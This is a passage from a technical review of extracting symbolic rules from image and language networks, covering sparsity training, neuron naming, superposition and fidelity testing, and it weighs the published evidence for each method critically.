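|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 |
| Most active kernels, chosen halfway | 90% | 77% | 79% | 30 |
| Most active kernels, chosen at the start | 89% | 86% | 87% | 24 |
| Random kernels | 90% | 87% | 87% | 17 |
| Random kernels, sparsity loss alone | 26% | 79% | 24% | 14 |
| Random kernels, no thresholds | 81% | 61% | 60% | 12 |

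Random assignment worked best. On the four sets with two or three classes, its rules were about a percentage point more accurate than the network. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that the kernels most active after conventional training are not the best ones for the new loss. The version that chose kernels halfway may also have done worse because it trained with the sparsity loss for only 50 epochs instead of 100. Another possible reason is that a kernel that responds to nearly every image will be among the most active for several classes, so their targets overlap. Two random sets of five kernels out of 512 rarely overlap.

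The comparison with Elite BackProp probably makes the new loss look somewhat better than it is. The figures for Elite BackProp match those of the 2024 study, which used one-tenth the learning rate and fewer images of the ten kinds of room.

### Grouping similar kernels without retraining

If redundant kernels make rules long, one can also merge them after training and leave the network alone. Padalkar and Gupta (2023), in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this in a version of NeSyFOLD called NeSyFOLD-G:

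1. For each kernel, find the ten training images with the highest norms.
2. On each of these images, compare the kernel's grid with every other kernel's grid by cosine similarity. Average the results over the ten images.
3. Put every kernel whose average is above a chosen limit into the first kernel's group.
4. Average the norms of the kernels in a group, and binarise this average as if it came from a single kernel.

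Cosine similarity multiplies the two grids position by position, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the grids' L2 norms. A grid with the values 4, 0, 0, 1 has a similarity of 1 with the grid 8, 0, 0, 2 and a similarity of 0 with the grid 0, 3, 0, 0. Cosine similarity therefore measures whether two kernels respond in the same places, regardless of their overall strength. If the grids are coarse enough, kernels for taps and for mirrors might end up in one group simply because mirrors tend to hang above taps.

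Each kernel gets its own group, and the groups can overlap. The rule learner therefore has as many literals to choose from as before, but each literal is an average, which should make it less sensitive to the quirks of a single kernel.

On MNIST, the traffic signs and the five sets with up to five classes, grouping cut the number of literals by 12% to 61% and changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. For example, the rules for five kinds of room shrank from 131 literals to 83, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%.

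With ten kinds of room, the rule learner found no rules in two of five runs without grouping and in one of five with it. Average accuracy was 20% without grouping and 30% with it. These averages seem to count a failed run as zero, in which case the successful runs averaged about 33% and 38%. Grouping therefore helped mainly by preventing a failure, and it produced longer rules.

Elite BackProp shortened the rules much more than grouping on every set that both studies tested except bathrooms and bedrooms, where grouping did slightly better. So near-duplicates account for part of the length, but removing much of the rest requires changing the network. Grouping also reduces the reader's work by less than it reduces the number of literals, because understanding a literal requires looking at all the kernels in its group.

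### Vision transformers

Vision transformers lack the units that these methods rely on. The model in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) cuts a picture into 196 patches and represents each patch by a list of 768 numbers. In each of its 12 layers, every patch can take in information from every other patch. An additional list, the summary token, collects information from the whole picture, and the classifier uses only this list.

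Unlike a value in a kernel's grid, a number in the summary token has no position. It may depend on any combination of patches, and each patch's contribution varies with the rest of the picture. This makes matching one number with one kind of object much harder.

The method, NeSyViT, replaces the classifier with a "sparse concept layer" of 128 neurons. Each neuron's activation z is the logistic function of a weighted sum of the summary token's entries. After training, NeSyFOLD's rule learner produces the rules, using a threshold of 0.5 for every neuron. Training uses a weighted sum of three other losses instead of the ordinary classification error.

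The contrastive loss makes images of the same class produce similar activations and images of different classes produce different ones. For an image i in a batch of training images, it is

−average over p of log [exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ)].

Here p runs over the other images of the same class as image i, and a runs over all the other images in the batch. The product zᵢ · zₚ measures how similar the normalised activations of images i and p are, and τ is an adjustable constant. The loss is low if image i is much more similar to images of its own class than to images of other classes.

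The entropy loss pushes each activation z towards 0 or 1. It is the average of −[z log z + (1 − z) log(1 − z)] over the activations. This expression equals 0.69 when z is 0.5 and 0.06 when z is 0.01 or 0.99. The L1 loss is the average activation, so it keeps most neurons off. For rooms and roads, the weights of the contrastive, entropy and L1 losses were 2, 1 and 1. For traffic signs they were 4, 0.001 and 0.001, so that network trained almost entirely on the contrastive loss.

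The next table compares the rules with those of the other methods. It gives rule accuracy, with the number of literals in brackets.

| Images | NeSyFOLD | Grouping | Elite BackProp | Sparsity loss, random kernels | NeSyViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 92% (28) | 93% (11) | 92% (12) | 98% (5) | 100% (2) |
| The same and kitchen | 84% (49) | 86% (31) | 86% (16) | 95% (7) | 99% (3) |
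| Desert, forest, street | 92% (26) | 92% (18) | 91% (7) | 97% (7) | 99% (3) |
| Desert, driveway, highway | 79% (60) | 80% (53) | 78% (23) | 89% (18) | 98% (5) |
| Five kinds of room | 64% (131) | 65% (83) | 67% (30) | 75% (8) | 98% (5) |
| Ten kinds of room | 42% (131) | 30% (184) | 44% (65) | 61% (29) | 94% (14) |
| Traffic signs | 75% (418) | 76% (320) | 85% (99) | 95% (43) | 98% (51) |

NeSyViT averages 98% accuracy with about 10 rules and 12 literals. An ordinary vision transformer, trained separately, averages 93%. The rules are more accurate than the transformer on every dataset except the traffic signs, where the transformer reaches 99%. Padalkar and Gupta report that NeSyViT's rules are 67% smaller than NeSyFOLD's, but they use the sizes from the version of NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp. Compared with the random-kernel version of the sparsity loss, NeSyViT reduces the number of literals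 from 17 to 12.

The largest accuracy gain over the ordinary transformer is on the ten kinds of room, from 76% to 94%. Both networks started from the same pretrained weights. Binarisation can only remove information, so the gain must come from the training, not the rules. Comparing the rules with an ordinary classifier on the same 128 neurons would show how much accuracy the rules lose, but Padalkar and Gupta report neither this comparison nor the rules' fidelity. An 18-point gain on classes as similar as bedrooms and hotel rooms needs independent confirmation.

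The extracted programs also give reason to doubt that the neurons stand for concepts. The program for the ten kinds of room has ten rules over ten neurons. Its first rule predicts a bedroom if neuron 14 is active and neuron 83 is not. A later rule predicts a home office if neuron 14 is active, and the last predicts a waiting room if neuron 83 is active and neuron 5 is not. Bedrooms and home offices share no obvious object that the other rooms lack. The neurons seem more like digits in a code for the classes. Such a code would satisfy the contrastive loss, which requires the classes to have different activation patterns but doesn't require any neuron to respond to one kind of object.

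Short programs can contain useless rules too. The program for deserts, driveways and highways begins with "if not buildings1, then highway", so its fourth rule, "if buildings1, then highway", applies to every image that reaches it. The fifth rule therefore never has any effect.

### Which network the rules explain

All these methods except grouping change the network, so the rules describe a different model from the one ordinary training produced. Suppose a hospital uses a network that is right on 90% of X-rays, then retrains it with a sparsity loss and again gets 90%. The two networks may make different mistakes, so they may disagree on up to 20% of the X-rays. If the rules agree with the retrained network on 87%, they may agree with the original on as few as 67%. The fidelity figures for the sparsity loss measure only agreement with the retrained network.

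Sparsity training sets out to change how a network works, so rules from the retrained network may not describe the original. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), describes the "universality hypothesis" that similar networks trained on similar data form similar internal circuits, but a network and its retrained version may not be similar enough for this to apply. Kasioumis and colleagues show one kernel that responded to trees, roads and cyclists before Elite BackProp and only to trees afterwards, and another that went from traffic signs and trees to traffic signs alone. Such kernels are easier to name, but if the original network confused cyclists with trees, the retrained network's rules might not show that fault.

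The objection doesn't apply if the retrained convolutional layers and the rules together become the classifier in use, because the rules then determine the class and don't need to reproduce the network's decisions. The version trained on the sparsity loss alone has to be judged as this kind of combined classifier. Its rules agree with its network on only 24% of images, because that network wasn't trained to classify, yet the rules are 79% accurate. Padalkar and colleagues call the result a stand-alone model and recommend it when having the smallest possible rule set matters most.

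Another problem is that the rules may contain little of the decision. The sparsity loss trains a kernel to be active on all images of its assigned classes and on no others. If this succeeds perfectly for a kernel with one class, such as "bathroom", the rule is "if kernel 145 is active, then bathroom", and the network has already distinguished a bathroom from a bedroom before the rule applies. Similarly, the rule "choose the class with the highest score" describes an ordinary network's final layer with perfect fidelity but explains nothing. The rules for 43 traffic signs come close to this, with 43 literals in total, an average of one per sign.

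Padalkar and colleagues found that, in the network trained with random assignment, the bathroom kernel responds to toilets and sinks, the bedroom kernel to beds, and the kitchen kernel to stoves and cabinets. However, they illustrate this with only the three images that activate each kernel most, and a kernel that detects bathrooms by any means would also tend to respond around toilets and sinks.

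The number of literals is therefore a poor measure of success when the training can change. Rules that reuse a tree kernel across several road scenes, as Kasioumis and colleagues intended, are more informative than the same number of rules with a separate kernel for each class. For a network already in use, grouping is the safer choice, even though its rules are longer. Anyone who retrains such a network instead should at least run the old and new versions on the same images and count how often they disagree.

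## Giving the neurons in a rule a meaning

Rule learners refer to neurons by number. Padalkar and colleagues explain NeSyFOLD with a rule of the form "if kernel 3 is not active, kernel 54 is active and no exception applies, then class 2". A computer can classify photographs with this rule, but a reader can't tell what the kernels detect. If kernel 3 responds to beds and kernel 54 to bathtubs, the rule becomes "if bathtub and not bed, then bathroom", which a person can compare with what they know about bathrooms.

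The names given to neurons don't affect a rule's predictions. If someone swapped the names "bed" and "bathtub", the rule would be just as accurate and just as faithful to the network, but it would mislead readers. Names need separate tests because fidelity and accuracy can't reveal a wrong one.

### Looking at the strongest images

Townsend and colleagues named ERIC's kernels by hand. For each kernel in the rules, they took the ten training images with the highest norms and looked for what they had in common.

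Some kernels were easy to name. For three of them, the strongest images were all of streets, but one kernel seemed to respond to walls, one to cars and one to crowds. Three others responded mostly to desert roads, and their images showed cliffs, bends in the road and patches of grass. The network learned these distinctions within streets and deserts without training labels for them.

The forest kernels were harder to interpret. One seemed to respond to tree trunks and another to treetops. Townsend and his co-authors called a third "grey" because some of its images had large grey areas. The images for a fourth had little in common except something in the centre, such as a car, a lake or planks of wood. They named it "TreesMisc" and suggest that it may respond to a pattern that people don't easily see. The kernel may also have no single meaning, and ten images aren't enough to tell.

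Even a clear name can leave out part of what a kernel responds to. The images that activated the "grass" kernel most strongly showed deserts with patches of grass. If the kernel responds to that combination, then "if crowd and not grass, then street" means "if there is a crowd and this doesn't look like a grassy desert, then street", which would be a more sensible rule than the one in the translation.

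The ten images that activate a kernel most strongly are also a tiny fraction of those on which its literal is true. If the kernel's norm is above ERIC's threshold on 4,000 training photographs, the name is based on 0.25% of them and may not fit the rest.

### Overlap with labelled objects

Padalkar and colleagues automated the naming with ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have marked the object that each pixel belongs to. Their procedure has four steps:

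1. Find the ten marked photographs with the highest norms for the kernel.
2. Enlarge the kernel's grid to the size of each photograph, which shows the region where the kernel is active.
3. For each object, calculate the share of the active region that it fills. Add up the shares over the ten photographs and rescale them to sum to one.
4. Name the kernel after the object with the highest score, together with any others whose scores are within a chosen margin of it.

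If a kernel scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1 door1".

The paper calls the score in step 3 "IoU", for intersection over union. The usual IoU divides the overlap by all the pixels in either the region or the object, whereas this formula divides by the region alone. The difference can change the name. Suppose a kernel's active region in a photograph of a bathroom covers 200 pixels:

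| Object | Pixels inside the region | Pixels in the whole photograph | Share of the region | Usual IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 100/5,100 = 0.02 |
| Sink | 80 | 100 | 0.40 | 80/220 = 0.36 |
| Mirror | 20 | 300 | 0.10 | 20/480 = 0.04 |

The best name is "wall" by share of the region and "sink" by the usual IoU. "Sink" is more plausible because the region covers most of the sink and very little of the wall. NeSyFOLD's score therefore favours large surfaces behind the object. The usual IoU has a weakness too, because it would give a low score for "bed" to a kernel that responds only to headboards, which are a small part of a bed.

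To test the names, Padalkar and colleagues took test photographs that the rules had classified correctly and looked at the region where each active kernel in the applied rule was active. They counted a success if they could see at least one of the objects in the kernel's name there. The success rate rose with the margin, which is unsurprising, since a kernel with more objects in its name has more chances to succeed. Kernels trained with Elite BackProp had a higher success rate overall despite having fewer objects in their names.

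This test covers only active kernels, so it would miss a "bed" kernel that stays inactive when the image contains a bed. That is the error that matters for a literal such as "not bed".

### Concept induction

The first two procedures use only the images that activate a kernel most. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, also use images that leave the neuron inactive. They trained a network called ResNet50V2 to recognise ten kinds of scene from ADE20K, such as bathrooms and highways, and named the 64 single neurons in a dense layer near the output:

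1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and note each neuron's highest activation.
2. Put photographs with at least 80% of that activation in a positive set, and those with at most 20% in a negative set.
3. Match the names of the objects in each photograph to a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia.
4. Search for a class, or a conjunction of classes, that fits the positive set and not the negative set.

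This search is called concept induction. It scores each candidate by its coverage:

coverage = (positive photographs that fit + negative photographs that don't fit) / all photographs in both sets.

Every name they obtained had a coverage of at least 0.96, but many of the names later turned out to be wrong. One likely reason is that the positive sets were much smaller than the negative sets. With 10 positive and 990 negative photographs, a class that fits one positive photograph and no negative ones has a coverage of 0.991.

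Dalal and colleagues therefore treated each name as a hypothesis. They collected up to 200 Google Images results for it and ran 80% of them through the network. They considered the name confirmed if at least 80% of these pictures activated the neuron. In one place they describe "activated" as reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, but their other figures fit only if any activation above zero counts.

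They ran a Mann–Whitney U test on the remaining pictures. The test ranks the activations for the neuron's own pictures and all the others together, then checks whether the neuron's own pictures rank higher than chance would explain. It doesn't assume that activations follow a bell curve.

For neuron 1, the search returned "crosswalk". The neuron was activated by 165 of 186 new pictures of crosswalks (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of pictures found with other names. In the second sample, its average activation was 4.17 on 47 pictures of crosswalks and 0.67 on 666 others (p < 0.00001). Most of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate it were computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K.

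Of the 50 neurons that were ever active, 20 had their names confirmed, and 19 of these also passed the statistical test. The exception was the neuron named "building", which was active on 81% of buildings and 73% of everything else.

Dalal and colleagues tried two other sources of names. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to match neurons with common English words, produced 8 confirmed names. GPT-4, a language model given lists of the objects in the positive and negative photographs, produced 27 confirmed names. However, many of GPT-4's names were scenes such as "Bathroom" and "Living Room", which are the network's own classes, so using them in a rule explains nothing. Concept induction gave more specific names, though people in a survey found GPT-4's easier to understand.

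### How a wrong name shows

A name can be wrong in two ways. The named object may be present while the neuron is inactive, or the neuron may be active without the object. The first test of Dalal and colleagues shows both:

| Neuron | Name from concept induction | Active on pictures of it | Active on other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 20 | Fire hydrant | 5.7% | 13.2% |
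| 43 | Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 60 | Paper towels and jar | 0% | 1.2% |
| 62 | Sideboard | 21.0% | 29.7% |

Neuron 20 was almost always inactive on fire hydrants. GPT-4 called it "Street Scene", and it was active on 69% of street scenes and 14% of other pictures. The photographs that led to the original name probably showed streets that happened to include hydrants. Similarly, neuron 62 was active on 95% of dining rooms, where sideboards are common. Neuron 60 was inactive on nearly everything, so no name would be very useful.

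If a rule contained "not fire hydrant", that literal would be true for about 94% of pictures of hydrants. A reader who trusted the name would misunderstand the rule, even if the rule classified every picture correctly.

Neuron 43 has the opposite problem. Its name counts as confirmed because the 80% criterion considers only pictures with a central reservation, but the neuron is also active on most pictures without one. At a higher threshold, 40% of the neuron's maximum, only about 20% of those other pictures still activate it. Whether a name is right can therefore depend on the threshold, so it needs testing at the one the rule uses.

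A network can still detect an object when one of its neurons has been wrongly named after it. The neuron named after fire hydrants was not a usable detector of them, but Dalal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on all 64 activations, and it recognised pictures of hydrants with 96% accuracy, so the information was in the layer.

### The same test on another dataset

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network, InceptionV3, and ten kinds of scene from the SUN2012 dataset. They collected up to 100 pictures per name. They confirmed the names of 32 of the 64 neurons, and 29 of those 32 passed the statistical test. The three that failed were named "cars", "plant" and "field".

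The method clearly works on more than one dataset, although this isn't an independent replication, because the two studies share authors. Sen Sarma and colleagues compare their 32 neurons with 19 in the original study, but 19 is the number of different names there. The number of neurons is 20, because two were called "skyscraper". The 32 neurons in the new study have 24 different names.

Six of the 32 neurons are named "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten classes. Others have stranger names, such as "broccoli, cheese" for neuron 60. This name passed the test, as 94% of the pictures matching it activated the neuron, compared with 39% of the others. A broccoli detector is of little use for classifying scenes, so the neuron may respond to food in general, or to something about how people photograph it. The test would still confirm the narrower name, because it checks whether broccoli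 activates the neuron but not what else does.

### Testing names on generated images

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, generate their test images instead of searching for them. They worked mainly on the second-to-last layer of image classifiers:

1. Select. Keep a neuron only if its 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times its median, which means that it responds strongly to a few images and weakly to most. Take its 20 strongest images.
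2. Hypothesise. Crop each image to the region where the neuron is most active and group similar crops. For each group, use a model trained on images and text to pick the two best-fitting names from a fixed list. A neuron can therefore have several names.
3. Verify. Generate images of each name with a text-to-image model. Measure the share that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original photographs do. Discard names that score below the average.

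For one neuron, the second step produced the names "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The neuron activated on 98% of the images generated from the first name but only 26% of those generated from the second, although both names had come from images that activated it strongly.

For a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, the average score was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. This overstates the improvement, because Ji and colleagues calculated their average after discarding the names with low scores. Without that third step, the average was 73%. Even this may overstate the improvement, since the first step had already removed neurons with no clear preference. So the method finds better names, but much of its advantage comes from leaving some neurons unnamed. That is sensible for a person studying a network, but someone reading a rule needs a name for every neuron in it.

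Generated images also have limits. The average fell to 75% on a network trained on satellite photographs, which look very different from what the text-to-image model usually produces.

Ji and colleagues also checked whether a named neuron affects the network's answers. One neuron responded mainly to cats' eyes, and switching it off reduced accuracy mostly on cats and their relatives.

### One neuron, several meanings

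All of these procedures can fail if a neuron responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If this neuron were labelled "cat", a reader would misunderstand any rule in which it was active because of a car. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand.

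The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several in each. The proposed remedy is to replace neurons with sparse-autoencoder features, like those in the rules for GPT-2's attention heads. The autoencoder takes a layer's activations, x, and computes a longer list of features

f = ReLU(Wx + b).

It then reconstructs x from f. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the features, so only a few are active at once. If each feature has one meaning, "feature 812 is active" makes a better literal than "neuron 54 is active".

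Replacing the neurons has drawbacks. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the rules may miss information in the original activations. There are usually more features than neurons, and each feature in a rule still needs a name. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) also warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Names for neurons may have the same problem. An easy check is to run the naming procedure on an untrained copy of the network and count how many names pass.

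There are also concepts that no single feature can match. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and each example as a point in space. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept's points from all the others. No such boundary exists if the other points surround the concept's points.

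Several features joined by "and", like the literals in a rule's antecedent, can pick out a concept that none of them matches alone, because each can exclude the points on a different side. But if a point outside the concept lies directly between two points inside it, no combination of active features can exclude that point and keep the other two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting features more finely can reduce the problem of mixed meanings but can't always solve it.

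### The evidence from late 2026

Several recent studies suggest that the problem of mixed meanings is smaller than it seemed. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) gives preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. About 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

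Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99–100% were in the new version. Cammarata attributes the original's confusing neurons to its architecture and to weak tools, not to superposition. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, the neuron has a single meaning, which neither "cat" nor "car" describes correctly.

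The report also quotes critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to a language model's output and reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has a single meaning even though its triggers have little in common. A reader needs to know the triggers to interpret a neuron in a rule's antecedent, so this finding helps less with naming literals than it first appears to.

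In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied what triggers neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and what effects those neurons have. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though some had several. Given a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe a language model's behaviour about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, which removes one reason for preferring the features.

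*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, an early image classifier, more completely and understandably than single neurons did. In language models, there may also be many neurons to name. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

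Most of the favourable evidence therefore comes from language models, and the main exception is a retrained version of one image classifier, InceptionV1. None of this evidence covers the VGG16 kernels in ERIC's and NeSyFOLD's rules. The results may not carry over to VGG16, because the original InceptionV1, a network of the same age, was much harder to interpret than the retrained version.

The favourable results also hold best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%, and that stronger activations are easier to describe. A threshold at the mean counts many activations that are much weaker than this as "true". A higher threshold would make the names more reliable, but each literal would be true of fewer photographs, and the rules could miss classes that the network recognises by adding up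 many weak activations.

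## Checking that the rules match the network

The basic check is to measure fidelity on inputs that weren't used to build the rules. Fidelity is the percentage of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. Rules that capture almost nothing about the network can still have high fidelity, and even perfect fidelity doesn't show that the rules use the same neurons as the network. For some networks, researchers can prove that the rules match instead of testing them on a sample of inputs.

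### Baselines for fidelity and accuracy

A rule that ignores its input can still be accurate if one class is common. In METABRIC's ductal-or-lobular task, 91.3% of the tumours are ductal, so a rule that always predicts "ductal" is 91.3% accurate. ECLAIRE's rules are 88.9% accurate, and the network is 91.2% accurate.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore consider AUC (area under the curve) more meaningful here. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random member of one class than to a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. Always answering "ductal" gives an AUC of 50%. ECLAIRE's rules reached 77.4%, the pedagogical tree 72.5% and the network 88.4%. If the researchers calculated AUC from the rules' final answers, it is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, and ECLAIRE's rules would be right on about 91% of the ductal tumours and 64%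 of the lobular ones. The rules therefore do contain some information about the rare class.

The baseline for fidelity is instead the share of inputs that get the network's most common answer. The ECLAIRE results don't include this share. The network is wrong on 8.8% of patients, so it could answer "ductal" for anywhere between 82.5% and 100% of them. ECLAIRE's fidelity of 89.4% may therefore be better or worse than that of a rule that always answers "ductal".

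The baseline also depends on how a study counts agreement. Odense and d'Avila Garcez extracted a separate M-of-N rule for each neuron in the final layer and measured how often each rule matched its own neuron. The rule for the digit 7, for example, is right whenever it and the network agree on whether an image is a 7. A rule that always answers "no" is therefore right 90% of the time with ten equally common classes and 97.5% of the time with forty. These are the correct baselines for the published scores, which are averages over the separate rules. The table uses the shorter rules (β = 0.1).

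| Images | Classes | "Never this class" | M-of-N rules | Share of the baseline's errors removed | Images with at least one wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti Faces | 40 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 96% | up to 4% |
| MNIST | 10 | 90% | 98.7% | 87% | up to 13% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 90% | 98.8% | 88% | up to 12% |

The rules are clearly better than the baselines. But if each of the ten rules is wrong on 1.3% of images, and no two are wrong on the same image, then some rule is wrong on 13% of images. The true share is probably lower, because two rules can be wrong on the same image, as when an image fails the rule for its own class and satisfies the rule for another. Still, a classifier built from the ten rules could agree with the network noticeably less than 98.7% of the time.

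For Fashion-MNIST, Odense and d'Avila Garcez evaluated the rules on 1,000 images. The search compares about 525,000 rules for each class, so if it used the same images to choose among them, part of the agreement between the rules and the network may be due to chance.

### The same answers for different reasons

Suppose every photograph in a test set shows both wheels and kerbs, or neither. The rules "if wheel, then street" and "if kerb, then street" would have the same fidelity, even if the kerb kernel has a weight of zero in the network. Adding more photographs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the rules.

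In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) used ERIC to extract rules from a network that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The first rule set used five kernels and agreed with the network on 98.2% of the X-rays. Agreement fell to 97.0% when they replaced three of the kernels with two others, and to 96.8% when they exchanged one more.

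These figures probably come from the 400 training X-rays, because the first rule set found 93.0% of the effusions, and 93.0% of the 40 effusions in the validation set isn't a whole number. If so, the three rule sets disagreed with the network on 7, 12 and 13 X-rays. Such small differences don't show which kernels the network relies on.

An intervention can show whether the network uses a kernel, because it changes the kernel's activations instead of the input. The experimenter runs the network on a photograph, replaces the kernel's activations with other values, and computes the later layers from those values. In the example, setting the wheel kernel to zero changes the network's output for a street but setting the kerb kernel to zero doesn't, so only the wheel rule refers to a kernel that the network uses.

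The replacement value matters because zero may be a value that the kernel never has on real photographs. The network's answer may then change only because the later layers receive unnatural input. An interchange intervention partly avoids this problem by using activations copied from another input as the replacement. As *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) explains, a researcher first supplies a simple model of how the network decides and matches the model's parts to parts of the network. The interventions then test whether the network responds as the model predicts.

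An extracted rule set can serve as the simple model. For example, the rule "if wheel and not foliage, then street" doesn't apply to a photograph of a forest without wheels. If one replaces the wheel kernel's activations with those from a photograph of a street without foliage, the rule still doesn't apply, because the foliage kernel is active. If one also replaces the foliage kernel's activations, the rule predicts "street". The share of such predictions that match the network's output after the same replacements is a stricter measure than ordinary fidelity, because it includes combinations of activations that the test photographs don't contain.

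If intervening on a kernel has no effect, that doesn't prove the kernel is irrelevant, since other kernels may carry the same information. In the X-ray network, switching off up to 70% of the kernels at random left the accuracy unchanged. The full network was 96.2% accurate. Accuracy was 94.3% with only the 19% of kernels that Ngan and colleagues could match to a part of the chest, and 93.0% with only the other 81%. Because the network loses little accuracy with either group alone, testing kernels one at a time could make all of them look unimportant.

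Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, make interventions part of the extraction itself. Their rules predict when the model's behaviour depends on a neuron, rather than when the neuron is active. For arithmetic, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Separate the calculations that the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Learn rules that distinguish them, using facts such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200".
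2. Replace the activations of a group of neurons with their averages, and count how many answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.
3. Discard groups that have little effect, and split the others until only single neurons remain.
4. For each remaining neuron, learn a rule that predicts which calculations change when its activation is replaced.

Here, a "neuron" is one number in a block's output, after the block has mixed the activations of its neurons. Sovrano and colleagues compared the group search with testing every neuron separately. The group search found 97.0% of the neurons with the strongest effects, using 2.14% of the computation.

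Researchers tested three language models with up to 7 billion parameters on arithmetic and on prompts designed to get around safety training. They found 1,749 influential neurons. For 399 of these (23%), the rule predicted the changes on new inputs with a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70. This measure is 1 for perfect predictions and counts as 0 for a rule that always makes the same prediction, so a rule can't score well just by always predicting the most common outcome.

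Replacing the activations of all the influential neurons at once made at least 97.6% of the correct arithmetic answers wrong. This is weaker evidence than the individual rules provide, because disabling many neurons could damage the model generally. But the same kind of intervention also corrected up to 72.8% of the arithmetic errors, which general damage wouldn't explain.

### Repeated runs and human readers

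If two extractions give different rules, a reader can't be sure that either describes the network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define consistency as how similar the rules' predictions are across different training sessions of the network. Because this definition compares only predictions, the three rule sets for the X-ray network would count as highly consistent, although they use different kernels.

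Kernels are directly comparable only within one network. Training usually starts from random weights, so kernel 12 in one network may have nothing in common with kernel 12 in another. Comparing rules from two networks requires first matching their kernels by what they respond to.

Published stability figures also combine several sources of variation. For example, ECLAIRE's rule counts varied across five splits of the data, but each split changed both the training data and the network, so the variation doesn't come from the extraction alone. Repeating the extraction on one fixed network, and then on several retrained networks, would separate these sources.

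Researchers have hardly tested whether people understand the rules, which is a separate question from whether the rules match the network. They have relied instead on the size of the rule set. In the X-ray study, one experienced medical professional judged which kernels were relevant to the diagnosis, but nobody measured whether doctors understood the rules or made better decisions with them. The survey by Dalal and colleagues asked people about the names of neurons, not about whole rules.

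In a direct test, people would receive the rules and a list of the kernels that are active for an input. They would predict the network's answer, then predict how it would change if one kernel were inactive. A second group without the rules would provide the baseline.

### An exact rule list

Testing on a sample of inputs cannot show that rules match a network on every input. For ReLU networks, one can instead derive the rules from the weights. Here, a neuron is "active" if its weighted sum is positive, not if its activation is above a chosen threshold. For each pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) applies this property to networks that choose actions.

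*NN2Rules*, by Lal and Mithal, uses it to build an exact list of rules. Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Each of these five words stands for 1 if it describes the tomato and 0 if not. The two hidden neurons are

A = ReLU(4 red + yellow + small + 2 medium + 2 big − 5)

B = ReLU(3 red + 2 yellow + 2 small + 3 medium + 3 big − 5),

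and the answer is "ripe" if A + B is at least 1.

Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so the formulas can be shorter. Let L be 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. Then

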